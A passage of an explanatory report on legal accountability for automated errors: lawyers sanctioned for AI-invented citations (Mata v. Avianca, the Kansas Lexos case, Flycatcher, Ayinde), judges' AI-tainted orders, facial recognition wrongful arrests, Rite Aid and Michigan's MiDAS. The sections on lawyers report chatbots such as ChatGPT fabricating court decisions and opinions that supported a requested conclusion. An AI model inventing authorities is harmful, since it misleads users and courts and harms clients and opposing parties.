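More accurate labels would not have made the cancellations lawful. A good reviewer would have removed the DEI label from the plastics history and the Boston Pops recordings, but DOGE might have cancelled those grants anyway, as it did about 400 others without the label. The reviewer might have kept the label on a project about inequality, and cancelling that grant for its viewpoint would still have violated the First Amendment. McMahon wrote that a label's accuracy did not matter, because the injury came from using the label as a reason to terminate a grant.

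Accurate labels would not have given DOGE authority over the grants either. If McDonald had made the decisions himself, the case that DOGE had usurped his role would have been much weaker. But he too would have violated the Constitution if he had chosen which grants to cancel by viewpoint or race.

The ruling does not fully compensate grant holders. McMahon declared the terminations unlawful and ordered the government to rescind the letters. She also barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds, but the NEH may still end a grant for lawful reasons specific to that grant. The order covers a certified class of grant recipients as well as the plaintiffs.

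She awarded no damages and did not order immediate payment, because a claim for money owed under a grant may have to go to the Court of Federal Claims. Fox and Cavanaugh were defendants only in their official capacities, so the judgment makes neither personally liable.

The scholarly associations were already pursuing a separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, with arguments scheduled for 29 May 2026, according to ACLS's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding* (2026). On 6 July 2026, the government appealed McMahon's ruling to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, where it is pending. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a case summary updated in August 2026, reports no order suspending the ruling during the appeal. On 5 August, the trial court ordered that 2.5% of the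 grant money be held in reserve for the plaintiffs' possible legal fees. Their lawyers had asked for 15%.

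## Lawyers who filed citations invented by AI

Judge McMahon compared the government's defence to an excuse that lawyers had been making since 2023. Those lawyers had asked a chatbot for court decisions to support an argument, filed what it produced without checking it, and blamed the software when the decisions turned out not to exist.

A reviewer's personal liability is clearer for lawyers than in any other field. A named lawyer signs each filing and, by signing, vouches for its legal claims, as was true long before chatbots existed. Anyone with a legal database can also find out in minutes that a case doesn't exist, whereas it takes an expert to judge whether a radiologist should have seen a cancer.

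### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known case began as a passenger's injury claim against an airline in the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their database subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such cases. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

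On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that he ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000. They also had to write to their client and to every judge falsely named as having written one of the fake opinions. Castel punished them for refusing to correct the record as well as for the original mistake.

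### The rules that courts apply

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a paper in a federal civil case certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. An invented decision does not count as existing law. The lawyer cannot delegate this duty, so trusting that a colleague checked is no defence. A judge may punish a breach only as severely as is needed to deter the lawyer, and others in a similar position, from repeating it.

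Federal courts disagree about whether a judge acting without a request from the other side can punish a lawyer for an honest mistake. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), asked only whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document. Federal courts in New York must find bad faith before they punish the lawyer. Bad faith can include *conscious avoidance*, which means knowing that something is probably true and choosing not to find out.

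Courts also have *inherent powers* to punish abuse of their proceedings without relying on a particular rule. A judge must find bad faith to use these powers, but can then go as far as deciding the case against the lawyer's client.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, applies the profession's model ethics rules to generative AI. The opinion is guidance; the binding rules are those each state adopts. Under the opinion, how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. Managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff meet their professional duties and are trained in the tools.

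These rules apply even without proof that anyone used AI. In July 2026, the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit sanctioned a lawyer who had cited two non-existent opinions and would not explain where they came from. Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) reports that the judges suspected AI but said they expected accurate work either way. They ordered the lawyer to pay the opponent's legal fees for the sanctions dispute and referred him to the court's disciplinary committee.

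### Kansas: five signatures and no check

Lexos, a company with patents on changing the image of a website cursor, sued the retailer Overstock in Kansas. In July 2025, five of Lexos's lawyers put their names to two briefs. One of them, Sandeep Seth, had used ChatGPT to find supporting cases and had not checked them or told the others. In one prompt, he told it to write, as a judge, an order rejecting Overstock's request, with case law in support. The prompt required support for a conclusion already chosen, whether or not such case law existed.

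Judge Julie Robinson listed 11 problems in the main brief. One was a citation to Hockett v. City of Topeka, a case that did not exist. Its case number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson had presided over. The other ten involved real decisions that Seth's brief misquoted, cited incorrectly or used to support points they did not support. Looking up the case names would have exposed only the invented case, because finding the other errors required reading the decisions.

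In February 2026, Robinson found that all five lawyers had breached Rule 11, and admonished them publicly. She set the other penalties according to each lawyer's part in the breach.

| Lawyer | Part in the two briefs | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Seth, co-counsel | Used ChatGPT and did not check its answers | $5,000 fine; loses permission to appear in the court; must report himself to state disciplinary authorities and file his firm's checking procedures |
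| Lead counsel, head of a second firm | Read neither brief | $3,000 fine; must file his firm's checking procedures |
| Senior lawyer at the second firm | Read neither brief | $3,000 fine |
| Local counsel | Read both and filed them, but did not check the citations | $1,000 fine |
| Junior lawyer at the second firm | Drafted other passages and made minor edits to Seth's brief | None |

The junior lawyer avoided a fine because his superiors had not asked or expected him to question the work of a lawyer with 30 years' experience. In the terms used earlier, he lacked the authority to review it. Robinson still held that he should not have signed without making his own inquiry.

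The second firm banned its lawyers from using AI, and its two senior lawyers argued that they therefore had no reason to suspect a problem. But the ban did not apply to Seth, who worked elsewhere, and Robinson noted that a ban without training, enforcement or checking would not stop the problem from happening again. She also criticised the two men for showing no remorse.

### New York: the client loses the case

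In another federal case, a client lost the right to defend itself because of its lawyer's conduct. Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of several companies that a toy maker had sued for trademark infringement. In June 2025, he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. It cited about 60 cases, 14 of which, by his own count, did not exist.

A lawyer for another defendant noticed and gave Feldman a chance to withdraw the brief. Feldman instead asked him to check a new draft. When Judge Katherine Polk Failla demanded an explanation, Feldman's response included a long quotation from *Fahrenheit 451*, a passage about ancient scribes, and another false quotation. A few weeks later, he submitted another brief that also cited a non-existent case.

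On 5 February 2026, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla found that Affable's lawyer, Feldman, had acted in bad faith. Before ending a case as a punishment, judges in her court weigh five factors: bad faith, harm to others, a pattern of misconduct, failure to correct it and the risk of more. All five counted against Feldman. Failla entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence, and damages were to be set later. A client is bound by its lawyer's actions, although it may be able to sue the lawyer for malpractice.

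Failla also allowed the lawyers who had exposed the errors to claim their fees. In what appears to be the same case, a New York federal judge later ordered the sanctioned lawyer to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge said the sanctioned lawyer had given the other lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly.

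### England: referral to the regulators

In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales dealt with two sets of lawyers in a single judgment, usually known as Ayinde. In a homeless man's claim against the London borough of Haringey, a barrister cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI to write the document, but the court did not believe her account. In a claim against Qatar National Bank, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with AI tools. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist.

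The court referred both lawyers to their professional regulators. It held that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings, which can lead to prison, but decided not to start them. She was very junior, and there were unanswered questions about who had supervised her.

### Supervisors, local counsel and firms

Courts often divide responsibility among everyone who handled a document. In January 2026, the federal court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania considered a memorandum that a new lawyer had prepared under a senior lawyer's supervision. It contained eight fake citations. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports that they came from one of the leading legal research tools, so using specialist software did not prevent them.

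The senior lawyer asked her local co-counsel to sign and file the memorandum, though neither of them had read the cases. She had fired the new lawyer by the time of the ruling, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania remarked that she had not explained why she didn't use the mistake as a lesson instead. The firing made the most junior person a moral crumple zone, to use Elish's term, but the judge punished the two lawyers who had signed off on the work. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that the senior lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service provider and her co-counsel had to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers.

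Lawyers from another state usually need a member of the court's own bar to sponsor them, and this local counsel often receives the finished document just before the deadline. In a Delaware ruling reported in November 2026, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached professional conduct rules over AI-generated authorities in a 2025 brief. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway.

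The Kansas local counsel had a similar excuse because he received both briefs on the day they were due. He also accepted responsibility and had voluntarily given up sponsoring out-of-state lawyers for a year, but he still had to pay $1,000. The two judges agreed that a late brief did not excuse the breach and differed only on whether to fine a lawyer who had admitted it.

Firms can be liable too. Under Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' breaches unless the circumstances are exceptional. State courts have similar powers. In June 2026, a New York state appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $8,000 and his firm $2,500 over a brief with fabricated citations (Loudon, 2026).

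A firm can reduce its exposure by acting early. The large firm Gordon Rees voluntarily paid more than $55,000 in legal fees after one of its lawyers cited invented cases in an Alabama bankruptcy court. According to the ABA Journal, the judge reprimanded the lawyer in November 2025 but did not sanction the firm, because it had taken reasonable steps to address the risks of AI and spent heavily to repair the damage.

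### Why nobody checked

Experienced lawyers keep filing citations without confirming that the cases exist. The check takes a minute or two, so skipping it is plainly negligent under the Learned Hand formula.

One reason is that invented citations look right. The Kansas local counsel read both briefs in full, and nothing caught his attention. In an earlier draft from the same case, he had noticed an incomplete citation, looked up the original decision and corrected it. ChatGPT's citations were complete and properly formatted, so they gave him no such cue. The false quotations also fitted Lexos's argument closely. Robinson called the invented authority "quite strong", which might have made a sceptical reader suspicious, but lawyers don't read sceptically when they need a case to support their argument.

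Time pressure contributes too. Seth's mother and aunt were dying when he wrote the brief. He said he had meant to check the citations and either thought he had or forgot. Robinson sympathised, but pointed out that he could have asked for more time or for help from his co-counsel. Feldman knew he could use a full legal database at a bar association library, but said he did not have time to go.

Having several signers can make each one less careful. If five reviewers each independently caught 60% of errors, together they would miss only about 1% (0.4^5). But in Kansas, the extra signatures made a brief look better checked than it was. Its five signers caught none of the errors, because the four who had not used ChatGPT left the checking to someone else.

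Feldman said he had run the brief through AI programs three times to check his citations. Failla did not find his account coherent, but held that he would have breached Rule 11 even if it were true, because he had not read the cases he cited. A second program may help to find errors, as the physicians' traffic-light warning did, but using one does not relieve a lawyer of the duty to read the cited cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. Those products have changed since the tests, so the figures are a poor guide to today's error rate.

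### Judges who signed AI errors

Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out false quotations and misdescribed decisions. The same month, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The original order misquoted the law and named people who were not parties to the case.

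Senator Chuck Grassley published the judges' explanations in October 2025. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his office's policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Each court had published a draft before anyone completed the usual checks.

In June 2025, in Shahid v. Esaam, the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside a divorce order that relied on two fictitious cases. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it. The appeals court fined the lawyer $2,500. Courts commonly ask the winning side to draft an order, but a judge who signs it without checking the law has not properly reviewed it.

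Rule 11 does not apply to judges, and they are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings. A party harmed by an invented citation in an order can appeal or ask the judge to correct the order. Someone must spot the error first, which is harder for people without a lawyer.

### Whether sanctions deter

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the main count of these cases. His database covers decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, usually fake citations. It leaves out allegations, except for a few cases where a court discussed suspected AI use without confirming it. It also includes people who represented themselves, so the total is not a count of lawyers.

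The July 2025 figure below comes from NPR (2025). *The New York Times* published the November figure, which Robinson cited. Charlotin gave the May 2026 figure on the database's page, and the legal software vendor Vaquill recorded the latest one.

| Date | Cases in the database | New cases per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 206 | – |
| November 2025 | 509 | about 2.4 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | about 5.1 |
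| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | about 5.0 |

The United States accounts for 1,492 of the cases in the latest total. The rise since 2025 suggests that deterrence is not strong. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping in 2023 that the publicity around Mata would "inoculate" other lawyers, and calls that hope naive.

But the number of new cases per day levelled off in 2026. If more lawyers and litigants were using AI by then, a smaller share of their filings may have contained invented cases. Sanctions and better software could both be reasons. The plateau might also reflect a limit on how many decisions the database can add in a day. The figures also lag behind behaviour. Feldman's first brief, for example, led to a final ruling more than seven months later. Charlotin told NPR that many invented citations never reach the database.

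The fines are often small. Robinson found that most courts had imposed between $500 and $31,000. Suppose a lawyer on a fixed fee needs three hours to check a brief and values each hour at $300. Checking then costs $900, so the risk of a $3,000 fine makes it financially worthwhile only if the chance of punishment exceeds 30%. Opponents have good reason to look for fake cases, so the real chance may well be higher, but it depends on the judge. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority declined to sanction a lawyer for false citations, although one judge wanted the same penalties as in other recent cases.

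Some lawyers reoffend even after a penalty. In April 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania fined a New Jersey lawyer $5,000 for filing invented citations a second time. Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026) reports that he had asked for a "modest deterrent penalty" of $950.

In Connecticut, Judge Janet Hall warned another lawyer in September 2025 that an "eye-catching sanction" might be necessary, according to Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'* (2025). In an Oregon dispute over a family winery, a federal court sanctioned both the lawyers and their client over 15 fake citations and eight fabricated quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). The court called the remedies extreme. But Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who file fake citations still win because they were right on the merits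 (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

Larger fines mainly influence people who weigh the risk before they file. Seth, by his own account, forgot to check, and the four other Kansas signers never considered that their brief might contain AI research. A fixed routine, such as naming one person to open every cited case before filing, would probably help lawyers like them more. Florida has moved in this direction with a new rule requiring anyone who signs a court filing to confirm that every cited authority exists and is accurately cited. A signature under Rule 11 already implies this, so the new rule will help only if its explicit wording prompts signers to check the citations.

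## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

A detective cannot confirm a facial recognition match by looking it up, as a lawyer can confirm that a cited case exists. The software finds people who look like the person in an image, and only other evidence can show whether one of them committed the crime. In several American cases, police made an arrest without such evidence, or relied on a witness who was probably responding to the same resemblance the software had found.

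### What a match shows

Facial recognition software converts each face into a set of numbers and measures how close two sets are. Police submit an image from the crime scene, often a still from a security camera, and the software compares it with every photo in a database, such as one of mugshots or driving-licence photos. It returns a ranked list of the closest photos. An examiner looks through the list and may pass a candidate to the detective on the case.

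A high rank means only that a database photo resembles the searched image more than most others in the database. Many systems return a fixed number of candidates, so the list is full even if the culprit's photo is not in the database. Police policies therefore usually treat a match as an investigative lead, a reason to look into someone but not enough for an arrest.

A larger database will contain more innocent people who happen to look like the culprit. According to *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a 2016 report by the Georgetown Center on Privacy & Technology, the FBI could search 18.4 million driving-licence photos from Kentucky alone. The table assumes a database of that size and uses hypothetical error rates. It also assumes that the list includes the culprit and every photo of an innocent person that the software wrongly accepts as a match.

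| Chance of accepting an innocent photo | Innocent photos on the list | Share of listed photos that show the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 184 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 18 | 5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 2 | 35% |

Good software usually ranks the culprit near the top, so the first candidate is more likely to be the culprit than these percentages suggest. A blurred or badly lit image makes that less likely, and if the culprit is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent.

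### Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit

In 2018, a man stole watches from a boutique in Detroit. An examiner ran a still from the security footage through facial recognition software, which returned Robert Williams's driving-licence photo. A detective put that photo in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the footage. The contractor picked Williams. The detective then asked for an arrest warrant, and a magistrate issued one.

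Police arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020. Jones (2026) recounts in *The Face of Criminality* that they held him overnight before showing him two images from the footage. Williams told them he was not the man in the images. An officer could have compared Williams's face with the images before arresting him.

The examiner, the contractor, the detective and the magistrate had all nominally reviewed the match. But the contractor only compared the footage with a photo, as the software had already done, and the magistrate relied on what the detective wrote in the warrant application. Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving out important facts, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case page by the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him. It also alleged that Detroit had no policy on facial recognition at the time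 and had not trained its officers in the dangers of misusing it.

No court ruled on these allegations, because the parties settled on 28 June 2024. Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports. The city also accepted new rules, which a federal court will enforce for four years. WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement over use of facial recognition* and ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* describe the main ones:

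- Police may not arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.
- Police may not put someone in a line-up because of a match alone. They need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.
- Examiners must tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that made a search less reliable.
- The city must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.

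Detroit must also review its cases from 2017 to 2023 in which police used facial recognition to obtain a warrant. If the review finds an arrest that lacked independent evidence, the police must notify a prosecutor (ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*).

The restriction on line-ups is the most important change, because calling a match a lead had already failed. Metro Times describes an earlier Detroit policy under which police could use a match only as a tip, not as the sole basis for an arrest. That policy was in force in 2023, when police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A witness had also picked her out of a line-up, so the match was not the sole basis for the arrest.

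### Why the witness's choice adds so little

Police might suspect someone because of a phone record and put that person's photo in a line-up. If the suspect is innocent, there is no particular reason they would look more like the culprit than the others in the line-up, so a witness who picks the suspect gives the police new evidence.

When facial recognition software chooses the suspect, an innocent suspect is in the line-up because they resemble the culprit, so the witness may well pick them as the closest lookalike. The ACLU of Michigan calls this a "rigged lineup" and says it led to every wrongful arrest involving facial recognition in Detroit.

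Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much difference this makes:

odds of guilt after the choice = odds before × (chance of picking the culprit ÷ chance of picking an innocent suspect)

In the middle row of the table, a candidate's odds of being the culprit are about 1 to 18, or 5%. If a witness would pick the culprit 60% of the time and an innocent suspect only 5% of the time, being picked multiplies the candidate's odds by 12 and raises the probability of guilt to 39%. But if the witness would still pick the culprit 60% of the time but would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.2 and raises the probability to 6%.

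The percentages for the witness are invented. A real eyewitness may also remember the culprit's height, voice or walk, but a photo line-up gives little chance to use those memories. The Allegheny call workers, by contrast, had information that their tool lacked. A detective can get information that a face match lacks from a phone's location, a receipt or an alibi. Asking another person to compare the two faces adds much less, even if that person looks carefully.

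### What an American claimant has to prove

A wrongly arrested person can sue the officer for violating the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. An arrest is lawful if the officer has *probable cause*, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable officer to believe that the person has committed a crime. This requires much less than proof. An officer can have probable cause to arrest an innocent person, so a claimant cannot win merely by showing that the software was wrong. If a magistrate issued a warrant, the claimant usually has to show that the officer deliberately or recklessly misled the magistrate, or that the warrant application was plainly inadequate.

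An officer who lacked probable cause may still avoid paying damages through *qualified immunity*. This rule protects officials unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time, which usually means that courts had already ruled similar conduct unlawful. Courts have decided few cases about facial recognition, so an officer can argue that the law was unclear.

Cities do not have this immunity, but under federal civil rights law they are not automatically liable for what their officers do. The claimant must show that the city's own policy, custom or lack of training caused the violation. Williams's allegations about Detroit's missing policy and training addressed this requirement.

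Woodruff's case shows how a line-up can protect police from liability. Officers ran a facial recognition search on a face from petrol-station video, then put Woodruff's file photo in a line-up, and the carjacking victim picked her. On 5 August 2025, federal judge Judith Levy of the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed Woodruff's claim against the officer who prepared the warrant. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Levy called the arrest and time in jail "troubling for many reasons" but held that Woodruff had not shown a lack of probable cause. The officer had not been immediately aware of evidence ruling her out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer argued that police should have kept investigating and said she would appeal.

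Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Vizcay Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied solely on a facial recognition match, although his department's policy was to treat matches only as leads.

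On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith of the federal court for the Eastern District of Kentucky refused to dismiss the case. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so Osorio still has to prove them.

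The two rulings are compatible, but together they create a poor incentive. A detective who shows a witness a lookalike chosen by software may be better protected from liability than one who arrests someone on the match alone, even though the line-up adds almost nothing to the evidence. Neither ruling binds other judges. Appeals from both courts go to the Sixth Circuit, which could decide whether a line-up like Woodruff's counts as corroboration.

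In a newer case, which is still pending, the claimant alleges that police withheld facts that cast doubt on a match. Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers, Florida, sued on 10 June 2026 after police arrested him on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, alleges that a facial recognition algorithm wrongly flagged him. According to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, the warrant application did not mention that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, which was five hours from Dillon's home, or that a search of licence-plate records had found no sign of his car nearby. If Dillon proves this, he will have a stronger argument than Woodruff that police misled the judge who issued the warrant.

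In a pending lawsuit in Nevada, Jason Killinger alleges that a Reno officer named Jager arrested him without probable cause. According to the complaint, Jager testified under oath in January 2026 that an arrest based on facial recognition required corroboration and that there was none, and he took full responsibility. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the suit also blames wider failures in the department. Jager's admission helps Killinger's case against him, but it does not prove that the city failed to train its officers.

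Other claimants settle without a ruling, so their cases do not create precedents that would help later claimants overcome qualified immunity. In 2025, a Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay $200,000 to Randal Reid, a Georgia man who had spent nearly a week in jail after a false match (Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*).

### Rite Aid: shop staff acting on alerts

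The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against a company for deploying a tool without reasonable safeguards, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency does not need to show that anyone lacked probable cause.

The drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from October 2012 to July 2020 to spot people it had previously identified as likely shoplifters or troublemakers. The software alerted staff when it found a match. *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores* (Zahn, 2023) reports that the FTC's complaint alleged thousands of false matches. Staff acted on these alerts by following customers around stores, searching them or calling the police. The FTC said the software falsely flagged women and people of colour in particular.

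Unlike a detective, these employees had no case file, and they had to decide quickly whether the customer in front of them was the person in an old image. According to Security Magazine, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not adequately trained them or warned them that the software could produce false matches. The FTC also alleged that the company had not regularly tested or monitored the software's accuracy after deployment, and had no procedure for tracking how often matches were false or what staff did about them.

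Rite Aid later switched to a system that let employees report a "bad match". The company told employees to use this feature, but the FTC alleged that it did nothing to ensure that they did. Without reliable reports, Rite Aid could not know how often the software was wrong. Even if employees had reported every error they noticed, the reports would have left out the ones they missed.

Rite Aid's December 2023 settlement with the FTC bars it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. If it uses such systems afterwards, it must run a monitoring programme to address the risks (Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*). Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*, and no court decided whether they were true. The case still shows what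 the FTC expects of a company that deploys this technology, and those duties fall on the company, not the shop assistant.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

Police in England and Wales also use *live facial recognition*, in which cameras scan people in a public place and software compares each face with a watchlist. If a face is similar enough to one on the list, the software alerts officers, who compare the two images and decide whether to stop the person. The police almost immediately delete the data of people who do not trigger an alert.

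Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018. One of his arguments concerned the *public sector equality duty*, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. Bridges said the force had never investigated whether its software was biased.

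The Divisional Court, which heard the case first, rejected this argument. It gave weight to a "human failsafe", which required two people, including at least one police officer, to agree with a match before anyone approached a member of the public. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). It held that the failsafe did not satisfy the duty, which concerns how an authority reaches its decisions and requires it to seek out relevant information. It also noted that people make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers, which is why judges in criminal trials warn juries about identification evidence.

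Even when officers treat all groups equally, human review cannot fix a biased tool by itself. If the software produces twice as many false alerts per person for one group as for another, and officers reject 90% of the false alerts for each group, innocent people in the first group are still twice as likely to face a wrongful stop.

South Wales Police relied on an officer's analysis of 290 alerts, which found no sign of bias. The table gives his figures by sex.

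| | Alerts | Correct | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| Total | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

The Court of Appeal explained that these figures could not settle the question, because nobody knew how many men and women had walked past the cameras. Innocent men were more likely than innocent women to trigger a false alert if equal numbers had walked past, but less likely if there had been twice as many men as women. The force could not recover the totals because it had deleted the data to protect people's privacy, but it could have tested the software separately on people whose race and sex it knew.

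The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data because it considered them commercially sensitive. The Court of Appeal said this might be understandable but did not excuse the force, because a public authority cannot delegate its equality duty. The court held that the duty applied even though the force was only trialling the technology.

Bridges also won on privacy, because the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The court declared the force's use of the technology unlawful, but it did not award damages or find that the software was biased.

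### The 2026 challenge in London

The Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition on a much larger scale. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, says on its page *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* that the force scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025. If the software raised one false alert for every 100,000 faces, it would have wrongly flagged 42 people that year.

On 23 February 2024, facial recognition software near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) records that the officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. Big Brother Watch says the stop lasted over 20 minutes, although Thompson had shown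 several identity documents.

Human review failed here even though the officers suspected an error. They had the authority to let Thompson go, but they treated the alert as something he had to disprove. Software designers can do little about this, but a police force can tell officers how to proceed when they doubt a match and when to end the stop.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued in May 2024. The force adopted a new policy that September after a review, and the two claimants challenged it in November. In December, they agreed to drop their claims about the old policy, and the force agreed to pay Thompson a settlement. Their remaining claim was that the new policy still gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras, in breach of the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly.

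The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, explained that broad discretion is not unlawful in itself, provided rules prevent officers from using it arbitrarily. They contrasted this case with an earlier one in which police could stop and search people on a hunch alone. The court found that the new policy met the required standard, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*.

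The judges did not decide whether the force's use of the technology was proportionate, or whether officers had treated Thompson lawfully, because the claimants did not ask them to. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that this left significant questions unanswered. The claimants also did not rely on the equality duty, so the Court of Appeal's ruling on the human failsafe still stands. Thompson sought to appeal, but no higher court appears to have ruled on the case by early December 2026.

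## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: findings with and without staff

Between October 2013 and August 2015, tens of thousands of people claiming benefits from Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had to rebut suspicions raised by software, as Shaun Thompson did in London. The agency's Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) generated fraud accusations that became final unless the claimant objected in time. The agency later reviewed these accusations and published separate results for those made by the software alone and those involving staff.

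### From a mismatch to a garnished wage

MiDAS followed fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling in a lawsuit over the system, Judge David Lawson called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". He described how a case moved through it:

1. The software compared the wages employers had paid with the claimant's eligibility for benefits. If it detected a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, by post or through an online account.
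2. The claimant had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. If no answer arrived, the rules required a finding that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency.
3. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant wrote that the mistake was unintentional. The software had no way to assess intent.
4. The software sent notices that ended any current benefits, demanded repayment and added a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
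5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the software demanded the money with interest and then had the claimant's tax refunds intercepted. If that did not cover the debt, the agency garnished the claimant's wages.

The notices explained why the agency believed it had overpaid someone, but not why it believed the person had lied. Many people learned of the accusation only after the appeal deadline. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* reports that the agency issued findings on claims dating back to 2007 and sent many to old addresses.

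Some discrepancies came from the agency's own arithmetic. Employers reported wages quarterly while people claimed benefits weekly, so the agency spread the wages evenly over the quarter. If someone earned $1,000 a week for five weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter, averaging would turn the $5,000 into about $385 a week for 13 weeks. The person would then appear to have worked while claiming benefits.

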